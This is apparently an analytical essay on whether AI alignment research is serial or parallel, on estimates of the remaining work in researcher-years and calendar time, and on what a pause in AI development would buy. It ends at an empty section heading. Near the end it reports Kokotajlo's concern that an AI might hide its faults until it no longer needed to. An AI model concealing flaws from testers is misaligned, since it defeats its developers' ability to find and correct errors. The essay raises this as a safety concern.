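Yudkowsky had compared safe AI with unsafe AI. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, distinguished alignment research that has to be done in sequence from research that people can do in parallel. He was answering researchers who said their work advanced AI capabilities but advanced alignment more. He thought that by advancing capabilities, they were mostly using up calendar time to get work done that others could have done in parallel later.

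Soares put what he called "AI psychologizing" at the parallelizable end. If developers built comprehensible AI systems and had good tools for looking inside them, a very large number of people could study how such a system thinks, each taking a different part. He doubted that developers would get that far. He put work at the serial end if it needs a theory of minds or of optimization (steering toward a goal), or if it depends on first finding the right concepts. He placed most current work somewhere between. His rule of thumb was that research close to observing the behavior of existing systems is more parallelizable, and research that needs a good conceptual framework is more serial.

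Two examples show why the rule is plausible. Fifty groups can measure how often fifty different chatbots flatter their users, all in the same month, because no group needs the others' results. But if nobody has a satisfactory account of what it means for an AI to have a goal, fifty groups trying to measure AI goals may all have to start again when someone produces such an account.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. One reader of *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, has its own sequence of steps. Researchers have to learn how to interpret a type of network before they can apply the method to a safety question, and each advance in method builds on earlier ones. Conversely, theorists can work on separate conjectures at the same time.

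Soares most favored agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decisions that MIRI had long pursued, partly because progress there seemed to him much more serial than most of the field's output. He did not want everyone to move into it, and he thought its chances were too poor to rely on it alone. He also gave a toy model with 1,000 person-years of work, a tenth of it in long serial pieces. He has argued elsewhere that alignment researchers do not "stack".

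His examples of serial work were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. He found it hard to imagine such results without a researcher retreating "to a mountain lair for a handful of years" to rework the concepts.

General relativity fits quite well. Einstein realized in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and he reached the final equations in November 1915. That first idea eventually led him to look for the geometry of curved spaces, which he needed for the equations, so a larger team in 1907 would have had trouble starting on them. But mathematicians had developed the geometry for their own purposes before Einstein knew he needed it, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn it. A large part of the total work was therefore outside Einstein's own chain of insights.

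Grothendieck fits less well. He did most of this work in and around Paris in the late 1950s and the 1960s, decades before he retreated to a village near the Pyrenees. He supplied the guiding concepts and held a regular seminar, and many students and colleagues worked in parallel with him to develop and write up the theory.

Both cases are also famous because they needed such long chains of insights. An estimate of how often important problems need a chain like Einstein's would have to include the problems that groups solved by accumulating many modest results. Both cases also show only how long such steps took people, and the AI systems that proved long-open theorems in 2026 may take such steps faster.

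### Does a field have to wait for a new generation?

Another reason Soares expected long delays was that technical fields, in his view, often grow up around subtly wrong concepts. The next generation learns the techniques built on those concepts, becomes skilled enough to see what is still confusing, and is young enough to find a new way of looking at the problem. He saw this pattern in the histories of mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he wrote, the field will be "hard-pressed to do that in five years", however large and well funded it becomes.

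The important number in this argument is the time each step takes. Even a short chain of three steps takes 75 years if each step lasts a human generation of 25 years, but it takes nine if each lasts three years. Soares thought that even 25 years would be fast for this kind of iteration. His case for a long delay therefore depends on whether a field has to wait for people to grow up inside it.

He quoted Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, on why it might. Planck wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a generation familiar with it takes over. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this on the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. Using software that groups papers by content, they found 3,076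 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the rise kept growing, so that after five years it made up for the collaborators' decline. The rise was largest, at about 38%, among papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, and there was no rise among those in the bottom quarter.

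The deaths came at times unrelated to how the subfields were doing, which makes this much better evidence than a historical anecdote. The results also held for sudden deaths alone, where the scientist had no chance to arrange a succession. A dominant figure does seem to hold some new work back. The scientists had rarely controlled grants or journals. Of the 452, only three had recently sat on a government funding panel, and three had been editors. The researchers think outsiders were simply reluctant to challenge a leading scientist.

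In Soares's account, the people who find the new framework have trained on the old one, and the newcomers' backgrounds are a problem for that view. Most had published little or nothing in the subfield before, but they were "not necessarily novice scientists", and many were established researchers from other areas. Their papers tackled the subfield's main topics, yet the growth came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield. These scientists brought their ideas from elsewhere, and they began arriving within a few years.

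Azoulay and colleagues also mention earlier studies of whether older scientists are slower than younger ones to accept a revolutionary idea, which is closer to what Planck claimed. Those studies found little evidence that they are.

This evidence doesn't refute Soares, because he was writing about changes that overturn a field's basic assumptions, and the newcomers did not overturn those of their subfields. The researchers also warn against applying their numbers to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations is more like pure mathematics than like medical research. And the study measures what happens when a leader disappears, whereas a young field might be stuck because nobody has thought of the right idea yet. But the study does weaken the inference from "the field needs new concepts" to "the field needs new people to grow up".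 If experienced outsiders can supply the concepts, recruiting physicists, economists or mathematicians could shorten a step that Soares expected to take much of a career.

### Is alignment an engineering problem yet?

One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are "almost uniquely serial among human activities". The reader argued that engineers divide their work much more easily, and cited how fast technology advances in wartime.

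Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the choice of examples was no coincidence. In his view, nobody yet knew what solving alignment would involve even in principle, so it was very far from a well-specified engineering problem. Once somebody invents a framework for solving it, many engineers could work in parallel on implementing and improving that framework. He referred to a 2013 MIRI essay that describes problems as passing from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. On this view, a country can speed up the engineering stage by adding people, but not the earlier stages.

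The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, provides some evidence for both sides. Physicists recognized nuclear fission around the end of 1938, and the project employed more than 100,000 people by 1944. This matches the order Bensinger describes, in which the basic science comes first and a large workforce follows. But the project also pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work in time.

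However, the project hit a conceptual problem when it was already at full size. In 1944 its scientists found that their plutonium would set itself off too early in the planned gun-type design. They reorganized the Los Alamos laboratory around a much harder design, which used explosives to crush the plutonium from all sides, and tested it successfully in July 1945. A large organization with a clear goal took a difficult and unexpected step in about a year. It could do so partly because a test would show unmistakably whether the bomb worked, and alignment researchers cannot count on having such a test.

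Bensinger's position is weaker if the stages aren't cleanly separate. Another of Soares's readers thought that people reason badly from first principles without feedback from experiments. If so, the framework might emerge from the engineering, and delaying experiments until the concepts are ready would make the chain longer. It is also hard to know in advance which work is serial. Another commenter noted that a field may need the results of parallelizable research to decide where to put its people.

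Another reply came from a reader who found Soares persuasive only if alignment needs a comprehensive theory. The reader accepted that such a theory would take a long chain of insights, but thought developers could perhaps get by with a "craft", a collection of methods that work well enough on systems of roughly human ability. They could use those systems to help improve the methods before building anything more capable, and then repeat the process. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity" because it works only as long as the methods stay ahead of the systems.

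MIRI's researchers did not require perfection either. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought current techniques were far from achieving even that. The disagreement is therefore about whether a craft would fail completely at some level of capability, in a way that people could not have discovered by testing weaker systems.

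The craft route still involves a chain, because each generation of AI helps to align the next, so work on one generation has to wait for the one before. But each step lasts only as long as the gap between generations of models, which is far shorter than the years Einstein needed, and the work within each generation can be highly parallel. If the route works, many short steps replace a few very long ones. Calendar time also matters differently, because developers who rush to the next generation leave less time for the current step.

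### Conceptual and empirical work in 2025 and 2026

The two camps have kept their positions as AI has improved. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field today to alchemy, with plenty of ambitious schemes but no underlying science for judging which could work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort rise gradually. If that holds, the company's researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and correct them as they go.

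If that assumption is right, much of the remaining work is empirical, and a laboratory can do a lot of it in parallel. If capabilities do jump, methods that passed every test on one system could fail on the next, and researchers could predict the failure only if they understood why the methods had worked.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a difficulty that remains even when progress is gradual. Nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI has the properties alignment is meant to ensure. Researchers have to measure proxies, such as how a system behaves in tests, and then argue that the proxies are good evidence of those properties. More experiments can measure a proxy very precisely, but somebody still has to make the argument. More evidence can even make the argument harder to check, because results that look independent may share an error.

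This gives the conceptual side of the dispute a more specific claim than it had in 2013, which is that some conceptual work has to connect the experiments to the conclusion. Little of it might be needed, though. One good argument for why a proxy is reliable could apply to thousands of experiments, and researchers could look for such arguments for several proxies at the same time.

Two other papers from 2026 also give concepts a central place. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* draws a contrast much like Yudkowsky's. It argues that progress toward general intelligence currently favors operational rigor, roughly the discipline of turning ideas into things people can build and measure. Alignment depends more on conceptual and epistemic rigor, meaning clear definitions and good reasons for one's conclusions. For example, to decide which behaviors a highly capable AI must avoid, its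 developers have to choose an ethical framework, so moral philosophy's trolley problems could become practical questions. This example is closer to Wei Dai's concern than to Yudkowsky's. It suggests that alignment needs philosophers, but leaves open whether they would have to work in sequence.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives a clear example of experiments that depend on earlier conceptual work. It separates three aims that people call alignment: making AI do tasks reliably, making it socially judicious, and preventing it from taking over. Pursuing one aim might come at the expense of another. Researchers could measure whether it does, but they can't state the question until someone has distinguished the aims.

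That step is short, because a single paper can propose the distinctions and many groups can then study the possible trade-offs at once. To show that alignment is deeply serial, someone would need to identify a long run of such steps, in which researchers can't reach each new concept until they have worked with the last. Soares's three rounds are the closest this debate has come to counting these steps, and he offered them as a hypothetical.

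## Which measure do estimates of the remaining work use?

Most published estimates of how much alignment work remains are in calendar time. A few are in researcher-years, and hardly any describe the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. The calendar-time estimates rarely include the number of people working, so two similar estimates can differ tenfold in the labor they imply.

### Four years, set by a deadline

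In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical challenges and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on large amounts of computing power to solve the rest of the problem.

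Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, discussed the plan in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He and his colleagues had picked four years because it was ambitious but seemed achievable, and because the results would still arrive in time to be useful if AI progressed very fast. The figure was therefore partly a guess about AI progress, and not an estimate of the work. Leike expected the project to take longer if AI models were still too weak to do useful alignment research, but then the problem would also be less urgent.

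Leike's milestones are a sequence of steps with a time for each, which is rare among these estimates. After two years, the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering. After three years, it should have nearly finished building the automated researcher, which would then have a year to work on superintelligence. Each stage depends on the one before, so the serial depth is 3, with steps of two years, one year and one year.

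The plan's team had about 20 people, and Leike thought it unlikely to grow beyond 100 within the four years, so its human labor would probably total at most 400 researcher-years. He expected most of the work to come from "millions of virtual people". If AI progress became very fast, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week. At a thousand researcher-years a week, they would do more in three days than 100 people could in four years. The plan's total labor therefore depends almost entirely on how much research the AI could do and whether people could trust the results.

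What happened next is little evidence about whether four years was enough. By May 2024, about ten months after announcing the team and well before its original deadline of mid-2027, OpenAI had dissolved it and both leaders had left. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised computing power. A team of 20 to 30 people would have done roughly 20 researcher-years of work in those ten months.

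### Decades, allowed for safety

MIRI's researchers have given much longer figures. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until the field has justified confidence that it can resume safely. They think reaching that point could take decades of dedicated research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a draft treaty in 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and also expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

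This is a planning allowance more than a forecast. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that world leaders could later settle for a shorter one. One reader complained that the proposal blurs the difference between needing decades and possibly needing them. The halt also has other purposes, and Scher and colleagues would expect governments to want years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment, misuse of AI and concentration of power even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

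Neither document specifies how many researchers would work on alignment during the halt. Over two decades, 600 people would supply 12,000 researcher-years and 6,000 would supply 120,000. The same reader pointed out that, besides time, alignment researchers benefit from money, talent, computing power and more capable AI to study. A halt would provide more time but might leave them with less capable AI.

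One possible condition for lifting restrictions that Scher and colleagues list is an alignment field with a "years-long track record" of solving problems. Part of the halt would therefore be waiting time, which hiring can't shorten.

Another way to express difficulty in calendar time is as a ratio. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum compares two estimates of the time needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The ratio is how long AGI would take if nobody built it until they were over 95% confident that it was safe, divided by how long it will take on the present course. The proposal's author thought that the leading companies' views implied a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.5, and that many researchers at places like MIRI gave significant weight to 2 or more.

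This ratio depends on AI progress as well as alignment. Suppose safe AGI is 15 years away whatever the companies do. The ratio is 1.5 if they are ten years from building AGI and 3 if they are five years away, although alignment is equally hard in both cases.

### Estimates in researcher-years

*How hard a problem is alignment* measures the remaining work in researcher-years. Its central estimate of the effort so far is about 10,000 researcher-years, and the author guesses that the field is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out detailed routine work. At 10%, the total would be 100,000 researcher-years, with 90,000 still to do. The post's full range for past effort, 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, would put the total between 36,000 and 270,000. The author calls the 10% a gut feeling, and doubling it to 20% would halve the total.

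The post converts this to calendar time by assuming that the field keeps growing by about 20% a year. In five years, the total work done would be two and a half times today's total, or a quarter of the job. The field would finish in a little under 13 years. The calculation treats every researcher-year as equally useful and ignores the order of the work, so the true figure could be much higher if the work includes a long chain of steps that must be done in sequence.

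The post's author was trying to place alignment on a difficulty scale by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP to "impossible". The labels aren't in order of person-hours, though one reader took the scale to measure roughly that. The author estimates that P versus NP will take 6,000 to 60,000 researcher-years in all, a small fraction of Apollo's 3.3 million or more, yet it comes after Apollo. The author concludes that, past Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem needs a kind of new idea that money and people can't easily produce.

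Two people who agree that alignment is "as hard as the steam engine" could still disagree about how long it will take, because the phrase can refer to different measures. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the 71 years of the invention, from 1698 to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam tractor in 1769. The labor estimate for steam engines instead covers two centuries of safety work.

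### How much work has the field done?

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists about 70 organizations that do technical AI safety research, with the year each began and an estimate of its full-time-equivalent staff. The active organizations had 604 technical staff in 2025. McAleese's model uses each organization's latest staff number for every year since it began, and adding up those numbers gives the field's total effort.

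| Years | Technical staff in each year | Researcher-years added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 2005–2009 | 20 | 100 | 150 |
| 2010–2015 | 50–56 | 315 | 465 |
| 2016–2020 | 108–154 | 640 | 1,105 |
| 2021 | 264 | 264 | 1,369 |
| 2022 | 386 | 386 | 1,755 |
| 2023 | 522 | 522 | 2,277 |
| 2024 | 605 | 605 | 2,882 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 3,486 |

The model's estimates for the early years are too high, because organizations usually start small. For example, the model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this work then, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure of 56 was too high.

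In an earlier version of the count, he assumed that each organization began with one person and grew steadily. Applied to the 2025 list, that assumption gives a total of about 1,900 researcher-years and about 25 people in 2015, which fits the commenter's memory. The listed organizations have therefore probably done between 1,900 and 3,500 researcher-years of technical work. If their staff grew by another 21% in 2026, in line with McAleese's long-run trend, the range would rise to about 2,700 to 4,200 by the end of the year.

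The count also misses people. Commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an academic who works on technical safety objected that much of this research happens in places that don't call themselves AI safety organizations. Conference papers also suggest that the count leaves out many researchers. The number of safety papers accepted each year at major machine learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026, while staff at the listed organizations grew about four and a half times from 2019 to 2025. Some of the new papers may come from researchers who now describe similar work as safety, but the listed staff seem unlikely to have written most of them.

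Earlier counts have also turned out low. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the technical field at about 300 people, and the new list has 386 for the same year. The careers organization 80,000 Hours also gave 300, but the only source a reader could find for that figure was the AI Watch database. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the 2025 count might be too low by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. This correction is probably too large, because part of the increase came from McAleese's switch to constant staff numbers, which raises the figures for early years without identifying more researchers.

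The total also depends on which kinds of work count as alignment.

| Who counts | Researcher-years through 2025 |
|---|---|
| Groups listed under agent foundations | 170–290 |
| All technical staff at the listed organizations | 1,900–3,500 |
| Technical staff plus policy, governance and advocacy staff | 3,500–6,400 |
| Anyone who spends over a quarter of their time on AI safety, counted in proportion | 3,600–27,000 |

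The first three rows come from McAleese's lists. The lower figure assumes steady growth and the higher one assumes constant staff. The last row is the estimate in *How hard a problem is alignment*, which runs to early 2026. That paper also gives an AI model's estimate using McAleese's stricter criteria, 5,000 to 7,500 researcher-years. The technical staff on McAleese's list can't account for that many, but the total fits if the model also counted policy and governance staff.

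Every reasonable definition of the technical field gives a total between roughly 2,000 and 27,000 researcher-years. For people whose main job is technical safety research, 2,000 to 7,000 is more plausible, and the top of that range allows for an undercount by half. In Soares's toy model, the work takes 1,000 person-years in total, which the listed organizations passed at some point between 2020 and 2024.

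The field is about 25 years old, but it did half of its work in the last two or three years, whichever assumption about staff growth is right. In agent foundations, by contrast, MIRI did most of the work over more than two decades, and by 2025 the list included only eight people in the area, just over 1% of the technical staff.

### Opposite conclusions from one record

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the number of researchers to argue against despair. It estimates that the field has about 150 full-time technical researchers, up from about five a decade earlier. As Christiano does, it argues that so few people should be expected to make slow progress. It says the field probably needs tens of thousands of researchers for several decades. Even 20,000 people working for 30 years would supply 600,000 researcher-years, more than twenty times the highest estimate of the work done so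 far.

Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", and one reader of that argument estimated the remaining work in calendar years instead. The reader thought that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, because a younger generation has to question the founders' ideas, and knew of no case in which anyone had sped this up. Alignment was then about 10 to 15 years old by this reader's count, so the reader concluded that it would need at least another 25 to 35 years. That subtraction is wrong, because taking 10 to 15 years from 30 to 40 leaves 15 to 30. On the reader's own assumptions, the wait could be as short as 15 years rather than 25.

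The two arguments start from much the same history but lead to different priorities. If the field has lacked labor, hiring is urgent, and the years of slow progress are weak evidence that the problem is hard. If fields mature at the pace of human generations, a hiring drive would hardly speed this up, and the world would need more time. In the life sciences, established outsiders brought in new ideas within a few years, which makes a fixed generational wait less likely but doesn't show that alignment only needs more people.

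The field's recent growth allows a rough test of whether progress follows labor or calendar time. If it follows labor, about half of all progress should have come in the last two or three years, compared with about a tenth if it follows calendar time. *How hard a problem is alignment*, written by someone who has followed the field since 2009, reports "real, substantive progress" in the last two or three years, especially the last one. This is only weak evidence for the labor view, because it is one person's judgment and because large language models became far more capable over the same period. That gave researchers better systems to study, which could have sped up progress even if the field had not grown.

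The table compares these estimates with the others. The last row is Soares's hypothetical about fields that form around subtly wrong concepts.

| Estimate | Measure | Figure | People assumed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Calendar time | 4 years from mid-2023 | 20, rising to at most 100, then AI equal to millions | How much work there is |
| Scher and colleagues | Calendar time | Potentially decades | Not stated | Labor, and how much of the time is for alignment |
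| Ratio of safe to expected AGI dates | Relative calendar time | From about 1.1 to 2 or more | Not stated | Labor |
| Reply to Soares | Calendar time | 25–35 more years | Any number | Labor |
| *How hard a problem is alignment* | Researcher-years | About 90,000 left | Field growing 20% a year | The order of the work |
| Forum case for a larger field | People and years | At least 600,000 researcher-years | Tens of thousands | The order of the work |
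| Soares's hypothetical | Serial depth | 3 rounds of new concepts | Any number | Labor |

### The serial share

Another reader asked Soares whether anyone had tried to estimate what fraction of the total research hours needed for alignment are serial. There seems to be no published estimate. Soares's toy model uses a serial share of a tenth, which he chose for illustration. Agent foundations makes up 8–9% of the technical researcher-years on McAleese's list, but this isn't evidence for the toy model's figure. It is the share of past labor that went to one mostly theoretical area, and it could be far from the share of the remaining work that has to happen in order.

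A fraction of hours is also an awkward way to describe a long chain. If alignment takes 100,000 researcher-years and a tenth of that lies on a single chain, with one person at a time on each step, the chain lasts 10,000 years, which nobody in this debate believes. A 30-year chain would be only 0.03% of the work, but the project would still take at least 30 years. A tiny serial share can therefore determine when a large project finishes, so a forecaster needs the chain's length in years.

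### What would make two estimates comparable?

To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know what each author would count as solving alignment, since a method for one generation of AI may take far less work than a method that holds for superintelligence. The reader also needs the remaining work in researcher-years, the number of researchers, how fast that number will grow, and how quickly they work compared with people today. Each estimate should also give the chain time at today's speed, with any waiting listed separately.

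Suppose that 90,000 researcher-years remain and the field has 1,000 researchers, growing by 20% a year. The longest chain takes 20 years, including 5 years of waiting for experiments. The researchers could supply the labor in about 16 years, but they could not finish the chain in less than 20. One forecaster could describe this project as 20 years of work and another as 90,000 researcher-years, and both would be right. If AI then doubled every researcher's speed without shortening the waiting, the chain would take 12.5 years and the labor would also take about 12.5 years.

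## What does a pause in AI development buy?

If the longest chain of research steps that must be done in order takes 20 years and the deadline is ten years away, hiring more researchers can't close the gap, but postponing the deadline can. A pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable AI systems, adds calendar time directly. It adds researcher-years only if people keep working on alignment during it, and it advances the longest chain only if they can take the next step by studying existing models.

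Suppose governments stop AI development for ten years, while 1,000 alignment researchers keep working at today's speed. The researchers contribute 10,000 researcher-years, and a chain of results that each depend on the one before can advance by up to ten years. The table applies these figures to three imaginary versions of the alignment problem.

| Problem | Total work (researcher-years) | Longest chain | State after the pause |
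|---|---|---|---|
| Large but shallow | 60,000 | 3 years | One sixth done |
| Small but deep | 2,000 | Five steps of 3 years each | Three steps done, and a third of the fourth |
| Needs a stronger model | 3,000 | Three steps of 2 years each, the last on a more capable model | Two steps done by year 4, then no progress |

The large problem is short of labor and would take a 60-year pause at this level of staffing, or 6,000 people working for ten years. The deep problem has five times the labor it needs, but the pause ends five years too soon. For the problem that needs a stronger model, the last six years of the pause add nothing to the chain, and the researchers would do better if the pause ended after four years.

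The number of researchers might not stay at 1,000. If the field grew by 20% a year during the pause, it would supply about 26,000 researcher-years, and if it shrank by 20% a year, about 4,500. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that a campaign for a pause could make AI companies unite defensively, marginalize safety researchers and give those researchers fewer resources. But a pause would also leave many engineers who now build more capable models looking for other work, and some could move into alignment.

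A ten-year pause may also delay very capable AI by less than ten years. Chips and ideas can accumulate while training stops, so progress may be faster afterward. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, said that developers who went back to racing after a deal collapsed might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Suppose superintelligence is four years away when the pause begins, but only one year away when it ends. It then arrives after 11 years instead of four, a delay of seven years. Kokotajlo proposed that countries agree in advance to destroy the data centers built since the deal if it breaks down.

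### Does slower economic growth help?

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked about slowing everything down at once. He believed that safe AI needs a longer chain of insights than unsafe AI, so he preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035. Wei Dai partly agreed and gave another argument that doesn't depend on serial depth.

Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000. The world currently does 10 units a year on unsafe AI and 1 unit a year on safe AI. Without economic growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If the economy grows by 5% a year and both kinds of work grow with it, the work done on unsafe AI after *t* years is

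10 × (1.05^*t* − 1) / 0.05

This reaches 1,000 after about 37 years, or about 35 in Dai's rougher figure. The world always does a tenth as much work on safe AI, so it has done 100 units by the deadline, or 5% of what safe AI needs. Growth moves the deadline 63 years earlier but doesn't change the amount of work done before it.

| | No growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Years until unsafe AI | 100 | 37 |
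| Units of safety work by then | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a rescue by then, at 1% a year | 63% | 31% |
| Units of safety work by then, if it grows 5% a year faster than the economy | 2,610 | 340 |

Dai wanted the calendar time because something might happen in it to improve the odds. In the third row, such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. Dai thought that growth might raise the yearly chance, but not by enough to make up for the lost calendar time. In this example, the chance would have to rise to about 2.7%.

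Yudkowsky added that the movement most likely to bring about a rescue was growing faster than the economy. The last row assumes that safety work grows 5% a year faster than everything else. Under that assumption, a stagnant world finishes safe AI with time to spare, while a growing one gets about a sixth of the way. Cotton-Barratt called this the strongest argument that growth might be harmful. However, he expected a richer economy to help the movement grow too, though probably less than proportionally, and he didn't know how to measure the effect.

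The commenter mwengler argued that a slowdown only delays whichever outcome was coming if it leaves the proportions of work unchanged. To change the outcome, the world would have to slow down while safety researchers did not. A pause in AI development is meant to do this by stopping capabilities work while safety work continues. But in Dai's example, a ten-year pause in a stagnant economy raises the amount of safety work only from 100 units to 110, and safe AI still needs 1,890 more. When very few people work on a large problem, a pause of any realistic length leaves most of it unsolved.

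Katja Grace thought Yudkowsky had the effect of economic growth backward. If the population stays the same, each person in a richer economy gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several, without handing it over to newcomers who have to learn the subject first. Growth should therefore make work less parallel and help the projects that are hardest to divide.

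Christiano agreed with her, and separated two meanings of "parallel": how many people work at the same time, and how small a share of the whole project each person does. Growth leaves the number of people working at any one moment about the same, but each person does a larger share of the project, which should help work that depends on one person's understanding. He argued that Yudkowsky could be right only if such work were several times more sensitive to the first kind of parallelism than to the second.

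Dai's example shows that the disagreement depends on how much of the 5% growth comes from researchers working faster and how much from adding researchers. If all of it comes from faster work, a chain of insights advances as far in 37 years as it would in 100 years at today's speed. If all of it comes from adding researchers who work at today's speed, the chain advances by only 37 years' worth. If researchers speed up by 2.5% a year and hiring supplies the rest, it advances by about 59 years' worth.

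Grace's assumption fits ordinary economic growth fairly well, because that growth comes mostly from higher output per person. It fits the recent history of alignment less well, because the field has grown mostly by hiring. This hiring is weak evidence of how a richer economy would affect the field, since people joined largely because AI had improved. Growth may also speed up manufacturing more than thinking, in which case a chain of insights would speed up less than Grace's argument suggests.

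### Decades with people, or a decade with AI

In July 2026, workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed with him (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026). Amodei wanted developers to pace their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This aim concerns the speed of risk prevention relative to AI development, so it doesn't imply a particular number of years or researchers.

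MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents their draft treaty as one example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that only a worldwide halt would last long enough. They think the United States might gain around six months by pausing alone, before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. With 1,000 researchers, six months provides 500 researcher-years and a sixth of the time needed for a research step that takes three years, while two years provides 2,000 researcher-years and two thirds of the time for that step.

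The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10^22. By Scher and colleagues' figures, two models from 2025 exceeded the upper limit: DeepSeek-R1 used four times as many operations and gpt-oss-120B used five times as many. The treaty would also prohibit research on better algorithms that lead toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI, so alignment researchers could keep studying it, but questions that can be answered only with a more capable system would have to wait.

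Scher and colleagues accept that drawback because they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. If so, building a stronger model to study the next step may cause such a failure. Their case for a long halt is strongest if theory can replace the experiments that would be too dangerous to run.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a shorter delay, in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while AI keeps improving. Its authors recommend this scenario but don't predict it. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI's mental abilities almost stop improving around 2035 in the scenario, once they match those of top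 human experts. Alignment researchers would therefore have new models to study in the first half of the delay and expert-level AI to help them in the second.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research. He found it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could finish it in a few years. Even with expert-level AI, he thought a few months would probably not be enough. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and repeat some training runs with a different design, and those delays add up. An AI might also hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers can't count on quick tests to reveal every mistake.

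These are claims about the length of the chain. At 100 times human speed, three years would contain 300 years of thinking. If Kokotajlo believes the job could still take years, he must expect either that the chain is extremely long or that much of it consists of training runs and other waiting. His reasons mostly suggest the latter.

The value of a pause also depends on how long the deal holds. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team gave a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or become much weaker before 2040. If the risk of collapse is the same each year, a planned ten-year pause with those odds lasts about seven years on average. A pause that ends after seven years still provides 70% of the planned researcher-years, which may be useful if the work consists of many separate improvements. If the work is a ten-year sequence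 in which each step depends on the one before, the last steps don't get done, and the earlier ones may be of little use without them.

The authors rejected Plan S, a full shutdown that aims for more than 25 years, partly because they expected such a deal to be even less stable. In a discussion of the scenario, a reader wanted to use the extra time to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could take on alignment. That would shorten the steps by changing who does the research. Kokotajlo thought that raising the whole world's intelligence that much was almost impossible within 30 years. Another participant, who had worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict computing power while letting algorithms improve, and thought that this alone could provide 15 to 30 years in many cases.

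Another commenter, who favors a ban on new models, thought that computing power was basically useless for the kind of theory MIRI does, and would remain so for a few more decades. If that is right, the theorists never reach a step that needs a stronger model, so a complete halt would not hold up their work. Someone who expects alignment to come from experiments on successive models would lose much more from a halt.

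### Plans for less time

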